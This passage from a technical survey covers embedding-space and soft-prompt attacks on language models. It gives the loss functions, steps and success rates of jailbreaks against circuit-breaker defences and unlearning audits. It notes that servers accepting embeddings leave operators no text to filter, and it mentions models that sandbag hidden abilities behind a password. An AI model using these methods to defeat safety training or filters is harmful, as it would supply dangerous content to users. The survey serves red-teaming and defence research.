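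The target was an agreeable opening that didn't include the answer, so the vector couldn't simply encode it. The researchers also decoded words from the network's intermediate layers, in case the facts appeared there and later layers suppressed them. Decoding only the last layer gave 25.5%.

The comparison with the original model favors the attack, because the attack had 100 attempts per question and the original model had one. Sampling 100 random answers from the altered model, with no attack, scored 27.8%. The attack was more accurate per attempt, with 9.7% of its answers correct once it had triggered the agreeable opening, compared with 3.6% for random sampling. Combining the two methods scored 38.2%, so at least some of the knowledge was still in the model.

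Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a good reason to be wary of such audits. They took facts from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, used each whole fact as the target, and counted how many vectors it took to force the model to produce it.

| Version of Llama 2 | Vectors needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Trained on the invented authors | 2.95 |
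| Trained on them, then made to unlearn (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 |
| Never trained on them | 3.07 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The attack "recovered" facts just as easily from a model that had never seen them, because the vectors supplied the information. In another test, one vector made a model print 150 random characters, and ten vectors made it print more than 400.

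This rules out any audit that puts the answer in the target, but not the Harry Potter result, where the target held no answer. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, also avoid the problem by using only universal attacks, on the grounds that an input that has to work for any question can't force one particular answer.

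### Circuit breakers, first with vectors and then with text

The best test of whether embedding attacks predict anything about text comes from circuit breakers, a defence by a team whose leader, Andy Zou, had also led the work on GCG. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse at the start of its reply. Circuit breakers are supposed to interrupt a harmful reply even after it has begun. Zou and colleagues compared the model's internal activations h with those of a frozen copy, h₀, and minimised two losses:

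on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))
on ordinary text: ‖h − h₀‖

The first loss turns the activations behind harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction, which tends to make the output fall apart. The second keeps everything else as it was. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | With circuit breakers |
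|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilled reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The embedding attack's success rate of 9.6% looked suspiciously low to anyone who knew the history of image defences, because the attack was unbounded. To others it looked like excellent news, since Zou and colleagues had described the attack as an unrealistically strong threat model.

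Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, who had both developed continuous attacks, re-evaluated circuit breakers later in 2024. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that their stronger embedding attacks, optimised separately for each request, broke the defence. As with thermometer encoding, the improved attack succeeded against an unchanged model.

Text attacks on the same defence soon improved too. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the same summer, notes that every attack in the original evaluation tried to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here are instructions". The defended model was moderately vulnerable to attacks that targeted other openings, such as the first item of a numbered list. It was highly vulnerable to attacks found by a search guided by its internal activations, even when the attack text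 had to be fluent.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) kept GCG's token search but changed its objective. At each step, the attacker samples replies from the model, has a judge score them, and prefers suffixes that make the harmful replies more likely. The success rate against circuit breakers rose from 2% to 23%, and reached 50% on a subset of requests where the attacker could start from a harmful reply the undefended model had given.

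The order of events suggests that the embedding attack was an early warning. But tokens only partly explain the original 2.5%. The later search also used 20 tokens and single-token swaps, and it did far better because it had a better target.

### Vectors that round back to the original request

Schwinn and colleagues had left the request's own vectors alone, for fear that changing them would degrade the answer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, change exactly those vectors and append nothing. If E₀ holds the original embeddings, they minimise

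L(E, y) + λ · ‖E − E₀‖²

with λ = 0.0001, so that the vectors stay near their starting points. Each search takes 100 steps. If the answer still contains a refusal phrase, up to three more searches follow, each starting again from E₀ with a longer target that continues into a heading or a numbered list.

When Li and colleagues rounded the finished vectors to their nearest tokens, they recovered the original request word for word every time. They describe the attack as stealthy because the visible prompt doesn't change. The same result means that rounding removes the attack entirely, leaving the plain request and any refusal it would normally receive.

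They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classified it as harmful. The table shows the results on the same 520 requests.

| Model | GCG | Appended vectors | Altered request vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38% | 49% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 18% | 76% |

The third column shows the method of Schwinn and colleagues. With a stricter judge and one final answer per request, it now succeeds 49% of the time on Llama 2, well below 100%. Much of the new method's lead probably comes from its retries, because after the first search alone it trailed the appended vectors on three of the four models when scored by refusal phrases.

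The measured success rate of an embedding attack depends heavily on the judge. With the appended vectors, Llama 3.2's replies contained no refusal phrases on 83% of requests, but the judges found only 18% of the answers harmful. Some replies agree to the request but contain nothing useful. In one, produced by the newer attack, Llama 2 offered instructions for a bomb and listed flour, water, salt and baking powder.

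Checking for refusal phrases can also undercount successful attacks, because a harmful answer that contains a listed word such as "illegal" is counted as a refusal. Of the 12 requests on which most of the 2024 attacks against Mistral failed, 11 contain the word "illegal", so Schwinn and colleagues may have slightly underestimated their success against that model.

### Hidden weakness or unfamiliar input?

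On one reading of these results, safety training never removed the harmful behaviour, and people didn't notice because searching over tokens is difficult. The circuit-breaker episode fits this reading well. Che and colleagues provide broader evidence from 65 models. They made nearly all of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. They ran five text attacks on each model and six attacks that changed its activations or weights, including an embedding attack. The more knowledge the embedding attack recovered from a model, the more the best text attack tended to recover.

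The circuit-breaker technique, one of the eight methods, produced a model that answered 26% of multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised this to 28%, while the best attack on activations or weights raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. A tester using only text attacks would have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge.

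The opposing view is that free vectors lie far from anything the model saw in training, so success with them is weak evidence about text. Training on text shows a model only one point in embedding space for each vocabulary entry, and doesn't teach it to refuse, or to do anything else in particular, between those points. If a single vector can force a model to output 150 random characters, then forcing a few words of agreement is little evidence of a special flaw in safety training. A harmful soft prompt also doesn't imply that a harmful hard prompt exists, as the three-token vocabulary showed.

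The attack by Li and colleagues weakens this objection, because each altered vector stays closer to its original token than to any other. With their step size, no number in a vector should change by much more than 0.03. However, tokens are so far apart that a vector can be closest to its original token without being close to it. The attack seems to be the language equivalent of an invisible change to an image. It suggests that language models are about as fragile as image classifiers when they receive the same kind of input, although an attacker who can only type cannot supply that input.

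The objection seems right about success rates. If nearly every model fails against free vectors, a 100% success rate doesn't show whether a model resists text attacks. Differences between models are more informative, though the correlation found by Che and colleagues comes from variants of one small model and may not hold for other models. A very low success rate usually means that the attack needs improvement.

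### Who can send vectors to a model

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the attack. Users of a hosted model normally can't, because the service accepts only text. But operators of vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, can turn on an option to accept embeddings in place of text, according to its documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. These embeddings don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. An older version of vLLM accepted them only for plain text completion, while the current version also accepts them at any position in chat messages.

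The documentation warns operators to enable the option only for "trusted users" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes a more serious flaw in how some versions loaded embeddings from users, which could crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Newer versions fix that flaw, but the fix doesn't stop well-formed vectors that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

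NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, promotes the same kind of input as a "secure alternative" to text because sensitive wording never reaches the server. But this also leaves the operator with no text to filter. Rounding each vector to the nearest token before filtering would expose the request behind an attack like that of Li and colleagues, but appended free vectors would round to meaningless text.

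The attacker still needs gradients to find the vectors. If the server runs a public model, the attacker can compute the gradients on a downloaded copy. If it runs a private variant, the attacker must find the vectors using another model, and the attack works only if they transfer to the private one.

Someone who holds the weights could also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training permanently. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with universal vectors on Llama 2. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on new requests. The vectors matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory. By 200 steps, however, their rate was between 67% and 90%, so the optimization had to stop earlier. The fine-tuning run was also short, and Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective, undoing the best unlearning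 methods within 16 steps. A person with the weights therefore gains little from vectors except that they use fewer computing resources.

Fine-tuning doesn't always recover a hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, with circuit breakers added. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the ability. The experiment didn't include an embedding attack, so we don't know whether one would recover more.

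Embedding attacks are most useful to people who can't or don't want to change a model's weights. If a server accepts embedding vectors as input, its users can get much of the power of fine-tuning through the attack. Developers can test a model exactly as it will be released, and because the attack takes only a few steps per request, it needs little enough compute to run repeatedly during safety training.

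## Measuring control per bit: activations against tokens

An attacker who can give a model arbitrary vectors as input has much more control over its output than one who can only choose tokens. Models might handle tokens more robustly than other inputs, or tokens might give the attacker fewer bits to choose. Fort tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring how much of a model's output an attacker controls per bit of input.

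He started from the dimension-mismatch hypothesis, which is that adversarial examples arise from the difference in size between a model's input and its output. A typical image classifier receives 150,528 numbers and chooses among 1,000 labels. With so many directions and so few labels, the regions for different labels can all meet close to almost any image, so a small change to the image can reach any of them. If the possible outputs greatly outnumbered the directions, most regions could not touch.

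This is hard to test on images, because the dataset fixes the number of labels. A language model that generates t tokens from a vocabulary of V entries has Vᵗ possible continuations. An experimenter can enlarge the output space by lengthening the target, and the input space by giving the attacker more positions.

### The attack multiplier and the attack resistance

Let a be the number of positions whose vectors the attacker controls, and t_max the target length at which the attack succeeds half the time. Fort's law is

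t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that one attacked position can fix.

To compare vectors with tokens, both sides have to be in bits. One position holds d numbers of p bits each, or d · p bits in all, and each output token takes log₂V bits to specify. If the attacker needs χ input bits to determine one output bit, then

d · p = χ · κ · log₂V, so κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V)

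Fort calls χ the attack resistance. If χ is about the same for all models, the multiplier should grow in proportion to the embedding width d, as long as precision and vocabulary stay the same.

For random targets, no attack can bring resistance below 1. An attacker with B bits has 2ᴮ possible inputs, and each yields a single output if the model always picks its most likely next token. The attacker can therefore produce at most 2ᴮ continuations, which excludes nearly all continuations longer than B bits.

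### One position, a hundred tokens

Fort drew both the context and the target at random from the vocabulary, so the model could not predict the target from the context. He added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens and optimised it for 300 steps, with no limit on its size. The eight models ranged from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and all used 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

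| Model | Width d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

A single position in Pythia-1.4B fixes an estimated 119 output tokens based on one set of experiments, or 128 when a second set is added. From the 70-million to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this multiplier grows 5.3-fold, while the width grows 4-fold and the parameter count 20-fold, so the multiplier follows width much more closely than total size.

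Fort also weakened the attack by letting it change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or by making one perturbation force n different targets after n different contexts. The law then becomes t_max = κ · f · a / n. On Pythia-1.4B, 12 combinations of these settings fell on the same line, which is good evidence that the amount of input the attacker controls determines t_max.

The attack also works when the attacked position is far from the target. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position still controlled about eight output tokens. Fort mentions that whoever controls the documents could exploit this in systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors.

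The evidence that χ is constant is weaker than the evidence for the law itself. Within the Pythia family, χ varies from 15 to 25, and the widest model has a lower multiplier than the second widest. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same width, precision and vocabulary, yet their resistances are 49 and 27 respectively. The formula doesn't explain this difference, so it must come from training. Phi-1 was trained mostly on Python code, which may make it harder to force the model to output arbitrary tokens.

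It is also somewhat unclear what "fixes" means. Fort defines success as producing the whole target, but he labels his curves as the fraction of target tokens that came out right. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Progressive Cramming*. They optimised a vector until Llama-3.2-1B predicted 99% of a passage correctly when given the correct preceding tokens each time. When the model had to write the passage by itself, it got 0.2% right, because the few errors came at the first or second token and made the rest go wrong. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports a similar problem with GCG prompts, which often pass the token-by-token check but fail in free generation.

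The basic effect holds under a stricter test. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target one token at a time and accepted only perfect reproductions. One vector still made Pythia-1.4B write more than 500 tokens of a book, although book text is easier to force than random tokens.

### The same model attacked with tokens

For comparison, Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a random 40-token context. His search tried every vocabulary entry in the first position, kept the best, and moved on to the next. Forcing one random output token half the time took 11.7 input tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. Fort's weighted average multiplier is 0.12, or about 8.3 input tokens per output token.

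| Pythia-70M | Free vector | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal bits per position | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | log₂(50,304) = 15.6 |
| Output tokens fixed per position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Positions needed per output token | 0.041 (about 1/24) | 8.3 |
| Input bits needed per output token | about 339 | about 130 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

The last row agrees with the resistances Fort gives. (In one place he prints 2²⁰⁴⁸ as the number of possible vectors, but 512 16-bit numbers give 2⁸¹⁹², and only that figure produces a resistance of 21.7.) A vector controls about 200 times as much output as a token but has about 525 times as many bits, so the token attack is 2.6 times as effective per bit. Even the least favourable token result, a resistance of 11.7 for a single output token, is lower than the vector attack's 21.7. Fort finds the token attack's advantage unsurprising, since models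 learn from tokens.

By these figures, a token carries fewer bits than an activation vector but is no safer per bit. Fort calls tokenisation a very powerful defence in some sense, because it leaves the attacker so few dimensions. But that defence weakens as prompts get longer. A prompt of 525 tokens has as many nominal bits as one activation vector that the attacker can set freely in Pythia-70M, and many current chatbots accept far longer prompts. At that length, the obstacle for a text attacker is the difficulty of searching for tokens that work.

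The law also implies that a wider model gives a token attacker no extra control, because the width cancels out and leaves a token multiplier of 1/χ. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, as Pythia models trained for tasks such as spam detection grew, an attack using random tokens generally gained less from each increase in computation. This is compatible with the law.

### How many of the 16 bits count?

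The comparison assumes that the network uses all 16 bits in every number, which Fort himself doubts. If Pythia-70M stored its vectors in 32 bits, the attack would probably work about as well, but the calculated resistance would double to 43. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a similar effect in model weights, where doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised storage capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

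If the network can distinguish only about 6 bits in each number, the resistance to vectors falls from 21.7 to about 8.3, the same as for tokens. With fewer than 6, vectors would give more control per bit than tokens, which would reverse Fort's ranking.

Any reversal would be limited, though, because resistance can't go below 1 even when only useful bits are counted. Vectors could therefore be at most 8.3 times as efficient as the token attack that Fort measured. Whatever the true precision, the two kinds of input are within about a factor of ten per bit, but they differ by a factor of 200 per position. This weaker conclusion is enough to show that most of the advantage of vectors comes from their size.

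### Two searches that could both do better

Fort's token search never revisits a token after choosing it, even though later choices may make that token useless. A better search could only raise the multiplier above 0.12, so that figure is a lower bound for token attacks, and 8.3 is an upper bound on the resistance.

Evidence from a larger model suggests that the true resistance can be much lower. The shortcut in *Claudini*, which puts the target inside the suffix, used 15 tokens to make the model output ten random ones. This ratio of 1.5 input tokens per output token is close to the theoretical limit of 1. A model with 70 million parameters is presumably worse at copying, so the shortcut might not work on it.

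Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that would make Pythia models output each of 100 random strings, 3 to 17 tokens long. They never found a prompt shorter than its target. They acknowledge that a failed search can't rule out a shorter prompt, but the counting argument implies that very few random strings can have one.

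The result for the vector attack is also only a lower bound. Tarasov and colleagues tried four learning rates on Pythia-1.4B, and the length of book text that one vector could reproduce rose from 188 tokens at the lowest rate to 558 at the highest. At 0.1, the rate Fort used, it was 274. His multipliers might therefore have been considerably higher with better tuning. Since both attacks could improve by unknown amounts, their ratio of 2.6 could rise or fall.

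### Is it really the width?

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, nearly replicated Fort's result independently. They placed one trained vector in front of a text and looked for the longest text the model could then predict with 99% accuracy. With strings of random dictionary words, the limits for the four Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters were 65, 72, 139 and 141 tokens. Fort's multipliers for the same models are 36, 70, 128 and 105. In both experiments, the 2.8-billion model made poor use of its extra width, and Kuratov and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained too little.

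They also found that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. With sixteen vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same single-vector effect.

However, their results are hard to reconcile with a constant resistance. The four models below have the same width and nearly the same vocabulary. The third column gives the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the random words, in bits, and the last column divides the vector's 32,768 nominal bits by that reduction.

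| Model, width 2,048 | Random-word tokens reproduced | Bits gained | Input bits per bit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 116 | 1,068 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 139 | 1,108 | 30 |
| OLMo-1B | 249 | 1,852 | 18 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 288 | 2,062 | 16 |

A vector of the same size gives nearly twice as much control over the newer models, OLMo and Mamba, as over the older ones. If this pattern continues, better-trained models will be easier to control with vectors.

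The number of tokens one vector can fix also depends on the model's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers without changing its width, briefly retrained it, and measured this number. One vector could fix 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full 36-layer model. They suggest that width stores the information and depth unpacks it. Wider models are usually deeper too, so part of the growth that Fort attributes to width may come from depth.

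The image version of the hypothesis has changed for a similar reason. Adversarial training makes a classifier much more robust without changing the number of pixels or labels, so a mismatch between the two can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more robust. This version explains differences between models with the same input size, which the 2023 version could not.

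Fort's experiments don't test the part of the hypothesis about small changes, because he didn't limit the size of his perturbations. He lists size-limited attacks as future work. His results show how much an attacker can control with a given number of bits, which is related to, but not the same as, the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Random text is a poor stand-in for a refusal

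Fort's models had no safety training to overcome, and his random targets, like those in *Claudini*, were far less predictable than the opening of a jailbreak reply. So the number of tokens in a target is a bad guide to how hard it is to make a model produce that target.

Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector could make a model reproduce a text perfectly if the model's total uncertainty about that text was below a fixed number of bits, regardless of the text's length. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a novel but only 792 tokens of random words, though it reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits.

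The same pattern holds for tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that, in more than 97% of attempts, adding at most ten tokens made Falcon and Llama models produce the word that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B would recite nearly half of a set of famous quotations, each in response to a prompt shorter than itself. Those quotations were already in the weights, so the prompt only had to select one.

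If a resistance of 8.3 applied to jailbreaks, a 20-token suffix, which carries 312 bits, would control about 38 bits of output. That is less than the information in three random tokens, but in theory it is enough to make the opening of a response nearly certain when its original probability was one in 200 billion. This suggests that a suffix too short to control much text could still be long enough to overturn a refusal, although the estimate is a long extrapolation from a model of 70 million parameters, and safety training might change the resistance.

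In another respect, a jailbreak is harder, because the attacker wants a competent answer and so needs the model to keep working normally after the attack. Tarasov and colleagues put a vector optimised to reproduce a passage in front of that passage, then asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the right continuation. Accuracy fell from 62% to about 41% (guessing would give 25%). On a test where models had to write out their answers, scores fell to almost zero, while a random vector did little harm. Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering". A vector that can make the model output hundreds of chosen tokens may also leave it unable to answer the attacker's question.

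## From soft prompts to text, and from one model to another

Most attackers can't use a soft prompt, because public services usually accept only text and attackers often lack the weights of the model they want to attack. To get around this, an attacker could convert the soft prompt into text that has the same effect on the same model, or transfer the attack to a different model, but neither works well with soft prompts. Adversarial text is much harder to find than a soft prompt, but it often works on models that weren't used in the search.

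### Rounding to the nearest token

The simplest way to turn a finished soft prompt into text is to replace each vector e with its nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, choose the token v whose embedding E_v has the largest dot product with e. If all embeddings have the same length, this picks the same token as ordinary distance, because in

‖e − E_v‖² = ‖e‖² − 2 e · E_v + ‖E_v‖²

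only the middle term then depends on v.

PEZ and similar methods round during the search, so they can correct the damage. With a finished prompt there is no such chance, and the nearest token may not be the least harmful choice. At the end of a successful optimisation the gradient is close to zero, so it gives no hint about which token to prefer. If rounding moves a vector by δ, the loss rises by roughly

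½ δᵀHδ

where H holds the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one axis and 1 along another. A token 0.5 away along the steep axis raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5. A token 2 away along the gentle axis raises it by only ½ × 1 × 4 = 2, but nearest-token rounding picks the steep one. Real tokens are usually too far away for this approximation to hold, and rounding also changes every position at once, although the optimiser tuned each vector to work alongside the others.

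Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, measured how much accuracy is lost in rounding. They optimised five vectors for each of 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, and then rounded them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Soft prompt | Same prompt, rounded | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.6% | 12.9% | 30.6% |
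| BERT-large | 52.0% | 11.0% | 32.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 46.2% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 41.1% | 6.2% | 23.6% |

Rounding destroyed between 71% and 85% of the accuracy and left prompts much worse than ones written by hand. These results come from small, old models and concern recalling facts, not jailbreaking. However, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that jailbreaks have the same problem, because the final projection discards the precision the optimiser has gained. Its own attack uses only real tokens throughout. A diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, proposes plausible tokens, and the search keeps those that lower the loss.

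### A soft prompt can round to almost anything

Khashabi and colleagues asked whether the rounded text has anything to do with what the soft prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an added penalty for distance from a text of their choice:

ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − p_text‖² / L

Here ℓ is the loss on the task, p_text holds the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ was 0.01. The experiments used 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages from a large text collection, including a line of program code, for a total of 62 texts. The last column below shows how closely the rounded prompt matched the chosen text, word for word.

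| Task | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, held near unrelated text | Match with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A match of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. So a soft prompt can classify film reviews almost as well as the best one available while its nearest tokens form an unrelated instruction. Staying near a correct description of the task did not help either. The average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6% there and 1.4% near an irrelevant text.

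Rounding maps each point in space to its nearest token, so infinitely many soft prompts round to the same text. A deep network can respond very differently to two points that round to the same token. In line with this, the constraint reduced accuracy by only 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% for the smallest. Very short prompts gave too little flexibility, and the match fell below 60% with four tokens.

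The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that the nearest text is no guide to what a soft prompt does, which is a problem for anyone trying to inspect one. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and reassures its customers with the harmless text that the prompt rounds to. The 2026 jailbreak whose altered vectors all rounded back to the original request is a real example of the same problem. The experiment doesn't show where an ordinary soft prompt ends up, because Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled their vectors towards the chosen texts.

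### Having the model put the vectors into words

Rounding treats each vector separately, but a language model can read them all together. Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, use the target model itself as the translator. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Optimise 200 vectors, appended to the harmful request, to make an agreeing reply more likely.
2. Feed the vectors to the model as if they were a user's message, and have it write a summary of the same length.
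3. Append the summary to the request as ordinary text and test it. If the attack fails, convert the summary back into embeddings and start the next optimisation from there.

The attack stops after 15 rounds if it has not succeeded. Successful runs took 6.4 rounds on average, at about 25 seconds each. The table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests.

| Model | GCG | LARGO | Summaries of random vectors |
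|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 42% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 51% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3 4B | 54.5% | 79% | 5.5% |

The resulting suffixes are dull, mostly fluent prose about topics such as delivery dates, reading speeds and dividend policy. Their average perplexity on Llama 2 7B was 65, compared with 3,250 for GCG's suffixes, so a perplexity filter would be much less likely to catch them.

The last column shows that an arbitrary irrelevant paragraph doesn't confuse the model as well as LARGO's do, so the text keeps some of what the optimiser found. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because LARGO gets up to 15 attempts per request and the random vectors apparently got one. An attack that works 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 26% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

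There is also some reason to doubt LARGO's lead over GCG. Li and colleagues gave GCG a 200-token suffix and the same number of search iterations as LARGO, but GCG's inventors used about 20 tokens and 500 iterations, and Jain and colleagues found that longer suffixes made GCG less effective. The success criterion was also lenient, since a reply counted if it repeated keywords from the request and contained no refusal phrases. One reply listed as a success gave advice on robbing a bank that was based on a late-delivery notice, and it began by recommending patience. With a stricter judge, LARGO's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 28%, and GCG's was 25.5%.

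LARGO was not compared directly with nearest-token rounding, so it's unclear how much better a summary is. Summarising seems to lose a lot as well, since a successful run typically went through five failed summaries first, even though every summary came from vectors optimised to produce an agreeing reply. LARGO makes up for this by starting each round from a better place. More text also helps, and success on Llama 2 7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300.

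### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that data-space attacks can transfer from one model to another, but that representation-space attacks don't unless the two models' representations are aligned. A data-space attack changes the input itself (the pixels of an image or the text of a prompt), while a representation-space attack changes the vectors inside a network. Soft prompts are in representation space, because every model has its own embedding table.

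They begin with a simple network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs a weighted sum of them, f(x) = w · φ(x). Another network holds the same information in rotated coordinates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The two rotations cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

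Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both networks, so data-space attacks transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the original network's output changes by w · δ and the rotated network's output changes by w · Qδ, which is generally different.

In the smallest example, two networks compute the same two numbers, a and b, from an input. Network A stores them as (a, b) and outputs the first, while network B stores them as (b, a) and outputs the second, so both output a. An attacker who finds an input with a lower a lowers both outputs. An attacker who instead subtracts 1 from the first stored number lowers A's output by 1 but doesn't change B's, because B's first number is b, which doesn't affect its output.

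In general, an attacker who may add a vector of length ε does best to point it along w. The fraction of the effect that carries over to the rotated network is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q is random, the rotated copy points in a random direction, and R is a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/H. This gives

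E[R] = 0, Var(R) = 1/H, E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

At a width of 4,096, which is common for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 1.2% of the effect carries over on average. Half the time it has the wrong sign and moves the other network away from the attacker's goal. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with H, but by their own formula the average falls only with the square root. The quantity that falls exponentially is the chance of strong transfer:

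P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For H = 4,096, the chance that even 10% of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

The result for data-space attacks is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function must give the same output for the same input. Real models only resemble one another, so a text attack on one may well fail on another. The result for representations depends on Q being random, and training might align two models more closely than a random Q would. Experiments are needed to test both possibilities.

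### Ten classifiers and eight language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. Each attack was a single perturbation meant to make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Attacks on pixels worked about as well on unseen networks as on the networks used to build them, or slightly less well. Attacks applied inside the network worked on the networks used to build them but mostly failed on the others.

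Optimising against up to seven networks at once didn't help attacks transfer. This fits the theory, since a new random rotation is independent of those the attacker has seen. Allowing larger perturbations raised success only on the attacked models. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks have diverged least there.

The pixel results are less impressive than they sound because the bounds were between 0.25 and 1.0. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, even the smallest bound is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.031. That might let an attacker draw a faint picture of the target class that any good classifier would detect.

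Gupta and colleagues tested whether soft prompts of 80 vectors transfer between language models. A soft prompt fits only models of the same width, so they sorted eight open models into groups with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. The 4,096 group contained a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They optimised five soft prompts on each model and tried them on the others in its group, and a judge scored how helpful and harmful the replies were. Hardly any soft prompt raised the score on another model.

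Some of these soft prompts barely worked on their own model, so their failure on other models shows nothing about transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this instability limits their conclusions. But soft prompts that worked well on their own model also failed on the others, and Wu and colleagues had already found the same failure with factual questions. When they moved a soft prompt unchanged from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, which has the same width, RoBERTa-base answered 0.11% of the questions correctly. The best result from the four such moves they tried was 6.27%.

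### One suffix, fourteen other models
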